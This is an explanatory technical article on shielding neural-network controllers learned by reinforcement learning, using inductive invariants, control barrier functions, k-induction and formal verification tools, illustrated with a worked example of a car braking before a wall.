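# Shielding Learned Controllers with Inductive Invariants Checked Only on Visited States

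## What does a shield do for a learned controller?

A shield is software that sits between a controller and the machine it drives, and overrides the controller when its next action could lead to disaster. Engineers want shields mostly for controllers learned by trial and error, because these are usually large neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in a situation that didn't come up in training. The shield lets the controller act as long as a separate safety argument holds, and takes over otherwise.

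That argument normally rests on an inductive invariant, roughly a set of safe states that the system never has to leave. Proving this property at every state takes a great deal of computation when the system has many variables, so several research groups have tried to check it only at the states the controller visits. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on details of the invariant, the proof and the shield, so the terms for those details come first.

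### A car and a wall

The state of a system is everything one needs to know now to work out what can happen next. An action is the controller's choice at one moment, and the dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The dynamics and a particular policy together form the closed loop, which runs from any starting state without further choices.

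Take a car driving towards a wall. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall and v the speed, both whole numbers. At each step the controller picks an action a from {-1, 0, +1}, that is, brake, coast or accelerate. Then

v' = max(0, v + a)

d' = d - v'

The new speed applies at once, so a car that brakes at speed 3 still covers 2 units in that step. The unsafe states are those with d below zero, where the car has gone into the wall. At d = 0 it is just touching the wall, which is allowed. The safety property is therefore that d never becomes negative. Every safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and any violation shows up at a definite moment in a run. "The car eventually parks" is a different kind of requirement because no finite stretch of driving can refute it.

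At d = 1, v = 3, the car has not crashed, but it will on the next step, because braking takes it to d = -1, coasting to d = -2 and accelerating to d = -3. At d = 2, v = 3, braking takes it to d = 0, v = 2, which avoids an immediate crash, but the car then crashes one step later whatever the controller does. A monitor that looks only one step ahead would therefore classify (2, 3) as safe, even though a crash is already unavoidable.

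Suppose training has produced the following policy. At distance 4 or more, accelerate if the speed is below 2 and coast otherwise; at any shorter distance, brake. Suppose also that the car always starts at rest, at distance 9 or 10. From distance 10 the run goes

(10, 0), (9, 1), (7, 2), (5, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1), (2, 0)

and the car stays put from then on. Those seven are the visited states of that run. The start at distance 9 gives seven others, ending at (1, 0), so the reachable states, meaning everything that some run can enter from a permitted start, number 14. And all states? The rules put no upper limit on speed or distance, but even with distances from 0 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 4 there are 55 states in which the car has not crashed.

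The difference matters because this policy has a bug. At (4, 3) it coasts into the doomed state (1, 3), although braking would have stopped the car in time. The bug is harmless from the permitted starts, because no run from them reaches (4, 3). But a car that starts at (7, 3) hits the wall in three steps.

### Why a good score proves little

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each situation affects that total according to how often the policy reaches it. If parking earns 1 and crashing earns -1, a policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips averages 0.99998 and one that never crashes averages 1, a difference no one will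 notice in practice. Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, observe that two policies can have the same mean reward and very different chances of a rare, very good outcome. They are concerned with rare successes, but the same arithmetic applies to rare crashes.

Testing is a limited way to rule out rare failures. A failure with probability p takes 1/p runs to appear on average, and after n runs without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash probability is still about 3/n. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) raises the same problem for agents built on language models, where observing even one rare failure can take an impractical number of runs, yet a one-in-a-billion failure could occur regularly across a billion users.

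A learned controller can fail often even when its reward curve looks respectable. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross a small grid beside lava, on tiles where it slips sideways with probability 0.1. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling in. Without a shield, it settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

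### Solving a game over every abstract state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts shields to reinforcement learning. Bloem and others had proposed shields two years earlier for reactive systems in general. The engineer must supply a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The abstraction is a coarse finite model that must allow everything the real environment can do and may allow more. It can be finite even when the real system has infinitely many states.

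An algorithm then combines the two into a game between the environment and the controller. The environment picks what happens next, within the limits of the abstraction, and the controller picks actions. The controller wins if play never enters an unsafe state. The states from which it can always win make up the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if the next state is certain to lie in that region.

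The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how a backward search computes the winning region. The search starts with the set of unsafe states. In each round, it adds every state in which the environment can answer any controller action with a move into the set. It stops when a round adds nothing.

The car makes for an easy game, since its environment has no choices. Among the 55 states, the first round adds those where even braking overshoots: (0, 2), then (0, 3) and (1, 3), then (0, 4), (1, 4) and (2, 4). Round two adds (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 4), and round three adds (5, 4). After that nothing changes. Ten states are doomed and 45 are in the winning region, which is easiest to see as the smallest distance from which each speed is survivable:

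| Speed v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest safe distance d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At (7, 2) the shield allows all three actions. At (5, 2) it forbids accelerating, which would lead to (2, 3). At (4, 3), where the learned policy has its bug, it allows only braking. It can never run out of actions to allow, because every state in the winning region has at least one action that stays inside. (This is what makes the region inductive, in the sense of the next section.)

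Alshiekh and colleagues work through a less trivial case, a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, between 1 and 2 flow in while a valve is open, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Their game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank. The search found this limit, which was not in the specification, by looking ahead, much as it found the car's stopping distances.

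They prove that such a shield is correct, meaning that no run violates the specification, and that it interferes as little as possible. Whenever it blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which that action would create a chance of a violation that no later choice could rule out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes classical shields as a local mechanism with a global guarantee. Their appeal is that testing one action at a time keeps the whole run safe.

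Both proofs depend heavily on the abstraction. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts that as a win for the controller's side, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. Counting it this way is sensible, since no controller can be expected to handle an environment that breaks the stated assumptions.

In the experiments, the program took 2 seconds to compute a shield for a robot in a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, and another 2 seconds for a simulated car circling a block. The car's shield received only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the 9-by-9 grid, the researchers also tried replacing the shield with large penalties for unsafe actions, but that learner never reached the shielded learner's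 top score. These problems are small, and the researchers gave the program an exact model of the grids, but the results show that a shield can keep a learner safe without hurting its performance when a good model is available.

### Before the choice or after it

A shield can check actions before or after the policy chooses one. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call "preemptive", gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. At (4, 3), the car's policy would receive a list containing only "brake". A post-shield, which they call "post-posed", passes on the policy's chosen action if it is safe and otherwise substitutes a safe one. At (4, 3), the policy would choose "coast" and the shield would replace it with "brake".

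The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield doesn't affect safety. Heck and colleagues show how to convert each into the other. The actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the list of allowed actions for a pre-shield, and a pre-shield becomes a post-shield once someone specifies what to substitute for an action that isn't on the list.

The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield does matter during learning. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have such versions, and that integration can be hard without one. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but when it replaces an action, the reward comes from an action the policy didn't propose. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the substitute's reward. Either way,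 the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The survey recommends crediting the reward to the action actually carried out. A policy can also submit a ranked list of actions and let the shield take the first safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid, only a version with three-entry rankings and no penalty for rejected actions found the best route.

The post-shield is the natural choice for a policy that is already trained, because it works without changing the policy or giving it the shield's state as an input.

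### How large a model can this handle?

The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game, and each extra variable multiplies the number of states. A robot arm with six joints needs an angle and a speed for each joint, which makes twelve numbers. Even with only ten possible values per number, that gives 10^12 states. Dropping variables that have no bearing on safety, such as the car's colour or destination, often shrinks the model enormously, but the variables that do affect safety remain.

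Könighofer and colleagues write that current shielding methods handle environments with "billions of states", and that real applications may demand far more. For this figure they cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), which shielded the arcade game Pac-Man and did not solve a safety game of the kind above. Without the dots, which affect only the score, one maze had roughly 10^12 states, compared with 10^50 for the full game. "Billions" is therefore an understatement, if anything, but no program solved those 10^12 states as a whole. The method looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately, and ran many small computations on pieces of about a million states each. The largest maze took around six hours on a single processor core.

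The ten-step horizon limited how much the shield helped. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it improved the learner's score, but the learner still won no games, because ten steps of foresight are too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. These shields also guarantee less than classical ones. They block an action when its risk, assuming the best possible play afterwards, is more than a set multiple of the risk of the safest action available. Heck and colleagues point out that individually tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one, so this rule guarantees no particular level of safety for the whole run.

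More recent work has not removed the limit. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a problem into parts and builds the shields in parallel, citing the need for shielding to scale better with problem size. Pranger and Könighofer say their own tool, Tempest, still lists every state explicitly and therefore suits only small state spaces.

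On the car, much of that effort is wasted. The search classified 55 states, but the policy only enters 14 of them from its two permitted starts, and the shield would not have intervened in any of those 14. Checking only those states would cover only this policy and these starts. Starting at (7, 3) is enough to expose the bug at (4, 3).

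## What is an inductive invariant of a controlled system?

The backward search left 45 states in which the car can still be saved, and braking from any of them leads to a state in the same set. A set with this property is an inductive invariant. Checking single steps is enough to show that a car in the set is safe, so there is no need to simulate a long run. Whether a set is an inductive invariant depends on the controller, so the definition starts from the closed loop.

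Write f(x, a) for the state that follows x when the controller takes action a. Under a policy π, the closed loop then follows the step rule F(x) = f(x, π(x)). A set of states I is an inductive invariant of this closed loop if it meets three conditions:

- Start: X0 ⊆ I, so every permitted initial state is in I.
- Safety: I ∩ U = ∅, so no state in I is unsafe.
- Step: if x is in I, then F(x) is in I.

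Together, these conditions imply that the system never reaches an unsafe state. Take any run x0, x1, x2, .... By the start condition, x0 is in I. If x_t is in I, then by the step condition x_{t+1} = F(x_t) is also in I. By induction, every state of the run is in I, so by the safety condition none of them is unsafe. This proves safety for runs of any length, though the step condition only concerns one step at a time. If the environment also affects the next state, for example through a gust of wind, the step condition must hold for every possible disturbance.

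In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) apply the same conditions to loops that contain a neural network. They say the step condition is often the hardest to check, because it involves the network and the physics together at every state in I.

### The car's stopping distance

A plain invariant is a property that holds in all reachable states. The property "d is at least 0" is an invariant of the car under its learned policy, since all 14 reachable states satisfy it. But it isn't inductive, even for a car that always brakes. The state (0, 2) satisfies it, but one step of braking leads to (-1, 1), which does not.

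What the property leaves out is speed. A car that brakes from speed v covers v-1 units in the next step, then v-2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to v(v-1)/2. That suggests the set

I = {(d, v) : d ≥ v(v-1)/2}

Let the backup controller β brake in every state. The start condition holds because the car starts at rest, where the required distance is 0. The safety condition holds because v(v-1)/2 is never negative when v is a whole number from 0 up. For the step condition, suppose that d ≥ v(v-1)/2 and v ≥ 1. Braking gives v' = v-1 and d' = d-(v-1), so

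d' ≥ v(v-1)/2 - (v-1) = (v-1)(v-2)/2 = v'(v'-1)/2

and the new state is in I. At v = 0 the car stays where it is, which completes the proof.

I is the largest inductive invariant of the braking car. A car outside I has less road left than its stopping distance, so it will crash whatever the controller does. Speed falls by at most 1 per step, so after t steps it is at least v-t, and the car travels at least as far under any other controller as under β. Any set containing such a state must therefore violate the safety condition or the step condition.

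### When a candidate fails

The same set I is not an inductive invariant of the learned policy's closed loop. The state (4, 3) is in I, since 4 is at least 3, but the policy coasts there and moves the system to (1, 3), which is outside I. The policy is still safe from both permitted starts.

*Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis, 2022) calls a state like (4, 3) a counterexample to induction because it satisfies the candidate property, but the system can go from there to a state that violates it. Finding one doesn't show that the system is unsafe, since, as *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (2020) notes, the counterexamples an algorithm finds may be states that no run can reach. If some run does reach (4, 3), the policy has a fatal bug. Otherwise, the candidate set is too large, and somebody has to strengthen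 it by removing the counterexamples while keeping all the reachable states.

One extra fact is enough for the car. From the permitted starts its speed never exceeds 2, so try

J = {(d, v) : d ≥ v(v-1)/2 and v ≤ 2}

At distances below 4, the learned policy brakes, and braking preserves both parts of J. At distance 4 or more, the car ends the step at speed 1 or 2 with at least 2 units of road left, and a car at speed 2 needs only 1 unit to stop. J is therefore inductive for the learned policy, so the bug at (4, 3) can never affect a run from these starts.

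Schultz and Dardik's example from distributed computing has the same structure. Clients take and release locks on servers, and no two clients may hold the same lock. That property alone isn't inductive. In a state where one client holds a lock that the server still lists as free, a second client can take the same lock. The first state never comes up in practice, but ruling it out in the induction requires an extra lemma that no client holds a lock listed as free. Schultz and colleagues automate the search for such lemmas. Their program generates many candidate facts, repeatedly adds whichever one eliminates the most known counterexamples, and leaves the final proof to a separate checker.

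A more mechanical way to strengthen a candidate is to delete the offending state and check again. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an n-bit number that starts at zero and changes only by even amounts, so it can never become the odd number whose bits are all 1. Deleting odd states one at a time takes a number of steps exponential in n, although a short formula fixing the last bit at 0 would remove them all. Deleting many states at once is faster but risks removing a reachable one, after which no further deletions can produce an invariant. The paper proves that any strategy for generalising from single-step queries needs exponentially many queries on some systems with short invariants, even with unlimited computing power.

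### Smallest and largest

The smallest inductive invariant of a safe closed loop is its set of reachable states, R. This set contains X0, and one step from a reachable state leads to another reachable state, so R always meets the start and step conditions. It meets the safety condition exactly when the policy is safe. Every other inductive invariant must contain R, by the same induction as before, because it contains the initial states, their successors, the successors of those, and so on.

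A policy is therefore safe from X0 if and only if some inductive invariant exists. Ranzato (2020), in *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants*, derives this from a general theorem about fixed points. The set of reachable states, R, is the least set X that satisfies X = X0 ∪ F(X), where F(X) contains the successors of all states in X. One can compute R by starting from X0 and adding successors until nothing changes, provided the process ends.

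For the car, all the sets so far nest inside each other:

| Set | States, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Reachable under the learned policy (R) | 14 |
| Strengthened candidate (J) | 32 |
| All states from which the learned policy never crashes | 35 |
| All states from which braking avoids a crash (I) | 45 |
| All states in which the car has not crashed yet | 55 |

The set of 35 states is the largest inductive invariant of the learned policy's closed loop. It consists of J and three other states, (3, 3), (6, 3) and (9, 3). At speed 3 the policy coasts until the distance drops below 4, so it stays safe only if the distance reaches exactly 3. This set would be awkward to write down and harder to prove anything about. J is smaller but takes one line to describe, and in practice a usable invariant tends to be such a compromise. A larger set covers more starting states, but the policy then has to act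 safely in more states.

### Sets in which a safe action exists

R, J and the 35 states depend on the learned policy, so retraining it may change all three. I has a second role that still holds after retraining, because from every state in I the car can stay inside I by braking.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forward invariance from control invariance. A set is forward invariant for a particular policy if F(x) stays in the set for every x in it, which is the step condition. It is control invariant if, for every x in the set, some action a keeps f(x, a) in the set. I is control invariant, although the learned policy leaves it at (4, 3). A control invariant set that avoids U proves that safe driving is possible from its states, but not that a given controller drives safely. Choosing an action that keeps the system in the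 set, for every state in it, gives a controller for which the set is forward invariant. If the set also contains X0, it is an inductive invariant of that controller's closed loop.

For systems with disturbances, *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) requires every state in the set to have an action that keeps the system in the set under all disturbances, so the controller must choose its action before it learns what the disturbance will be. The union of two such sets is also control invariant, since each state can keep the action it had in its original set. The union of all control invariant sets that avoid U is therefore the largest such set. For the car, this set is I, because no controller can save a car outside I. It is also the winning region of the shielding game.

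The intersection of two control invariant sets, however, need not be control invariant. In {(3, 1), (3, 0)}, the car brakes at once and stops. In {(3, 1), (2, 1), (2, 0)}, it coasts one step and then stops. Both sets are control invariant, but they share only (3, 1), and every action leads away from that state. So there is in general no smallest control invariant set containing a given start state, and we must fix a policy before we can speak of the smallest set.

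Computing the largest control invariant set means running the backward search until it stops, but with continuous variables it may never stop. According to *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016), this can happen even for linear systems. Special structure can make the computation much easier. The car's states have an ordering, since more distance and less speed never hurt, so a minimum distance for each speed describes the whole set. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses similar threshold tables for systems with such an ordering, and processes grids of more than a billion cells in about 100 milliseconds. Many systems have no such ordering. For example, a robot arm that moves away from one obstacle may be moving towards another.

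### From program proofs to barrier functions

The three conditions come from computer programming. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flow of control and imposed a condition on every command, so that if a run starts with a true proposition, every proposition it reaches is also true. Cousot (1990) traces the essence of the idea to work by Goldstine and von Neumann in 1947 and by Turing in 1949. According to Ranzato, the version with a single set and three explicit conditions probably dates from a 1982 paper by Cousot and Cousot.

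Control engineers drew on a 1942 result by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, who worked out when a solution of a differential equation that starts in a set can remain there. Roughly, each point of the set must have other points of the set arbitrarily close to it in the direction of motion. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides an English version of his German-language paper. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the modern form of the condition, which describes the set by a smooth function h that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The set is invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point where h = 0.

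The test only has to hold on the boundary, because a continuous path can't leave the set without crossing it. The gradient of h must also be nonzero there. For example, if h(x) = x³ and the system moves left at speed 1, the derivative of h is zero at x = 0, so the test passes even though the system leaves the set.

In discrete time a system can jump over the boundary, and checking only the boundary is no longer enough. For the car, let

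h(d, v) = d - v(v-1)/2

This is the safety margin, the distance from the wall at which a braking car would stop. At speeds up to 3, the learned policy brakes in every state with margin exactly 0, so checking only these boundary states would miss the bug at (4, 3), where the margin falls from 1 to -2 in one step.

A barrier certificate turns the three conditions into inequalities on a function B, usually with the opposite sign to h. In discrete time they are:

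- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(F(x)) ≤ B(x) whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

The set where B ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant. In continuous time, dB/dt ≤ 0 replaces the last line. Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* introduced the term "barrier certificate" in 2004 for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* explains the method's main advantage, which is that it avoids computing the reachable states. One only needs to find a function whose zero level separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones, and solvers can then check the inequalities.

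For the braking car, B = -h works, and braking leaves B exactly constant. For the learned policy it fails immediately. On the run from distance 10, the margin h goes

10, 9, 6, 4, 2, 2, 2

so B climbs from -10 to -2. The car is never in danger, but the inequality forbids any loss of margin at all, however much the car has to spare. In effect it makes every level of B a wall, when only the zero level needs to be one.

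Control barrier functions remove this excess. In the form that Ames and colleagues present, h is a control barrier function if in every state some action a achieves

dh/dt ≥ -α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary the margin may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and at h = 0 the condition becomes Nagumo's. If α(h) = h, for instance, the margin after time t is at least h(0)e^(-t), which never reaches zero.

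Suppose a real car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance at speed v is v²/10, so take h = d - v²/10. If u is its acceleration, then dh/dt = -v - vu/5, and with α(h) = h the condition for a moving car works out as

u ≤ 5(h/v - 1)

At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop. With 60 metres of road left, h = 20 and the limit on u is 0, so the car may coast but not accelerate. With 50 metres left it must brake at half strength or harder, and with 40 metres left it must brake at full strength.

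Wang and colleagues give the discrete-time counterpart, which requires that some action a satisfy h(f(x, a)) ≥ β(h(x)). Here β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0, not the backup controller. With β(h) = h/3, no step may use up more than two thirds of the margin. Both runs of the learned policy pass this test, and coasting at (4, 3) fails it. The test also forbids accelerating at (7, 2), where the margin would drop from 6 to 1, although the shield built from the winning region allows it. Correcting earlier and more gently therefore leaves the policy fewer actions to choose from.

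In continuous time, this form loses no generality in principle. Ames and colleagues prove that if some controller keeps the system in a closed and bounded set, and h has a nonzero gradient on the boundary, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some α. Finding a suitable h is still difficult, and Wang and colleagues state that no universal formula exists.

### Looking back more than one step

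One can also assume more about the past instead of strengthening a candidate. A property P is k-inductive if it holds in the first k states of every run and any k consecutive states that satisfy P can only lead to another state that satisfies P. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction. The idea comes from hardware and software verification, and *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) is among the works that apply it to control.

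*Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) gives an example with three variables x, y and z that start at 0, 1 and 2. At each step the values rotate, so that x takes y's value, y takes z's and z takes x's. x and y always differ, but ordinary induction can't prove it, because the values 0, 1, 1 satisfy the property and rotate to 1, 1, 0, where x and y are equal. The property is 3-inductive, because if x and y differ in three consecutive states, then all three original values were different, and x and y must also differ in the next state.

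The same method works for "d is at least 0" in the braking car example if the car's speed never exceeds 4. The longest path that stays safe until it crashes is (5, 4), (2, 3), (0, 2), (-1, 1). It has three safe states, so the property is 4-inductive, and no one has to come up with the stopping-distance formula. If the top speed is higher, k must be larger.

For the learned policy on a road of unlimited length, no k is large enough. A car at speed 3 can coast through arbitrarily many safe states before it reaches (4, 3) and then crashes. If we add the condition v ≤ 2, the car can crash only from (0, 2), and the only state that leads there is (2, 3), which violates the condition. The property "d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 2" is therefore 2-inductive. Looking back over more steps helps when the unreachable states that break the induction lie on short paths, but long paths require a lemma such as v ≤ 2.

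In principle, k-induction cannot prove more systems safe than ordinary induction can, because any system it proves safe also has an ordinary inductive invariant, the reachable set. Similarly, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states that a system is safely controllable exactly when it has a control k-inductive barrier certificate. The advantage of k-induction is that more simple properties suffice for a proof, but each extra step adds another copy of the controller and the dynamics to the check.

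In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a spacecraft steered towards a docking point by a neural network would reduce either its distance from that point or its speed within k steps. This property concerns progress, not safety. With two layers of 256 neurons, the proof failed in many regions of the state space for every k they tried. They then retrained with 20 neurons per layer and a reward for approaching directly, and proved the property in all 71 regions into which they had divided the states. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, and the slowest proof took about 72 minutes.

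In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to serve as the barrier function B. Their conditions let B rise by up to ε in a single step, provided that k steps after any state with B ≤ 0, B is no higher than it was at that state. Because B can rise temporarily, it must exceed (k-1)ε on the unsafe states. These conditions suit systems that repeatedly move towards danger and back again. B = -h would still fail for the car's learned policy, which loses margin as the car approaches the wall and never regains it.

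## How does formal verification establish an invariant?

A candidate set I fails the step condition if some state in it leads to a state outside it, so verification tools search for such a state. For a policy π and dynamics f, the query is

find x such that x ∈ I and f(x, π(x)) ∉ I

Any solution is a counterexample to induction. If a solver proves that no solution exists, the step condition holds at every state in I. The start and safety conditions give similar but usually easier queries. A solver can also run out of time or memory, which leaves it unknown whether I is an invariant.

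The car's learned policy is simple enough that we can settle the query by hand. Braking never leaves the set I, where d ≥ v(v-1)/2, and neither does accelerating at the low speeds where the policy does it. The policy coasts at distance 4 or more and speed 2 or more, and coasting leaves I when d - v < v(v-1)/2, that is, when d < v(v+1)/2. At speed 2 this would require d < 3, which is impossible because d ≥ 4. At speed 3 it requires d < 6, so (4, 3) and (5, 3) are counterexamples. The smaller candidate J also requires v ≤ 2, which excludes every state with speed 3 or more, including both counterexamples, and its query has no solution. This argument covers roads of any length, whereas checking states one by one would never finish.

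### Exact solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers automate this kind of case analysis. One part of the solver chooses which simple conditions, such as d ≥ 4 or v < 2, to treat as true. Another part checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, the solver records the conflict and tries another combination. Ruling out every combination proves that the query has no solution.

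A neural network adds many more cases. In the most common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function called ReLU. Each neuron therefore outputs either z or 0, so a network with N neurons has up to 2^N combinations of cases, although many can't occur together. Mandal and colleagues note that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast on all of them.

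The physics can be just as hard to handle. For sines and exponentials, engineers often use dReal, an SMT solver that works to a numerical tolerance. If dReal finds no solution, that proves none exists. If it reports one, the state may satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the report doesn't necessarily disprove the candidate, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out.

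### Polynomials and sums of squares

Another family of methods finds the invariant and its proof together. The engineer writes the barrier function B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and an optimiser searches for coefficients that satisfy the barrier conditions. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but easy if the polynomial is written as a sum of squares. Finding such a sum is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem with good solvers.

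Suppose that dx/dt = -x³, that the system starts with |x| ≤ 1, and that the unsafe states have |x| ≥ 2. Let B(x) = x² - 1, which is at most 0 on the initial states and positive on the unsafe ones. Then

dB/dt = 2x · (-x³) = -2(x²)²

which is never positive, so B is a barrier certificate. If a polynomial p only has to be nonnegative where g(x) ≥ 0, the optimiser looks for a sum of squares s such that p - s·g is also a sum of squares. Wherever g is nonnegative, so is s·g, and therefore so is p.

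The sum-of-squares method generally needs polynomial dynamics, control inputs and barrier functions, and someone has to choose carefully which terms the polynomial may contain (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*). Neural policies don't usually fit this form. Failing to find a sum-of-squares certificate also doesn't prove that a barrier function is invalid, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

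The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 terms in two variables, 210 in six and 1,820 in twelve. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) ran a sum-of-squares tool called PRoTECT on linear systems with four, six and eight variables. It took 0.8, 7.7 and 67.8 seconds, roughly nine times as long for every two variables added. They also warn that the optimisers work numerically, so any candidate they produce still needs a formal check.

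### Bounding what a network can do

Bound propagation replaces the exact network with upper and lower limits on its output. Suppose a network computes y = max(0, x) - max(0, x-1) for x between 0 and 2, and we need to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The true range of y is 0 to 1.

The simplest approach passes intervals through the network. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between -1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose, because the method can combine the first term's value at x = 2 with the second term's value at x = 0. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each term as a function of x. On this range the first term equals x and the second lies between 0 and x/2, so y lies between x/2 and x. The lower limit is now 0, which is exact, but the upper limit is still 2.

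Splitting the range at x = 1 completes the proof, because the property holds on both halves. On the left half, the second term is 0 and y = x. On the right half, y = x - (x-1) = 1. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier finishes with a region when the bounds prove the property there, reports a counterexample when they show a violation, and otherwise splits the region and tries again.

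### Splitting the inductiveness proof

Network verifiers handle networks well but often can't express the dynamics, while SMT solvers handle the dynamics but struggle with large networks. Zhou and Tripakis assign each part of the proof to the tool that suits it. They introduce an intermediate predicate, the bridge, which describes pairs of states and actions, and replace the step condition with two smaller ones:

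- If x is in I and a = π(x), then (x, a) satisfies the bridge.
- If (x, a) satisfies the bridge, then f(x, a) is in I.

Together these imply the step condition. The network appears only in the first and the dynamics only in the second.

The algorithm builds the bridge piece by piece. It starts with all of I as one piece and uses a bound-propagation tool to find limits on the network's actions there. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether every state in the piece, combined with every action within those limits, leads back into I. If so, the algorithm adds the piece and its action limits to the bridge. If every combination leads outside I, the candidate is not inductive and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it splits the piece and repeats the process.

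In the test, a network steers an object around a two-dimensional maze. The object's position is (x, y), the network outputs (a, b), and each step moves the object to (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The candidate invariant is the rectangle with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95.

Splitting can help, for example, with a piece near the right edge where x is between 0.90 and 0.95 and a is at most 0.2. The bounds allow x = 0.95 together with a = 0.2, which would take the object to 0.97, outside the rectangle. But the network may output 0.2 only near x = 0.90. After a split at 0.925, an object starting in the left half reaches at most 0.945. If the new bounds show that a is at most 0 in the right half, an object starting there can't go beyond 0.95, and both pieces pass.

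The baseline was the monolithic method, which gives Z3 the network and the dynamics in a single query. In a second set of experiments, an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1 scaled each movement, and the researchers trained new networks for these conditions. All networks had two hidden layers. Times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| Neurons per layer | Fixed steps, monolithic | Fixed steps, split | Variable steps, monolithic | Variable steps, split |
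|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 0.73 | 40 | 0.83 |
| 48 | 410 | 0.52 | 3,002 | 0.42 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.42 | over 3,600 | 0.46 |
| 64 | over 3,600 | 0.76 | over 3,600 | 0.61 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.94 | over 3,600 | 5.23 |

The monolithic method timed out on every network larger than 2 × 56, and with variable steps it failed at that size too. The split method finished in all 18 cases. It proved the candidate inductive in 17 and took 2.2 seconds to disprove it in the other, a network with 128 neurons per layer.

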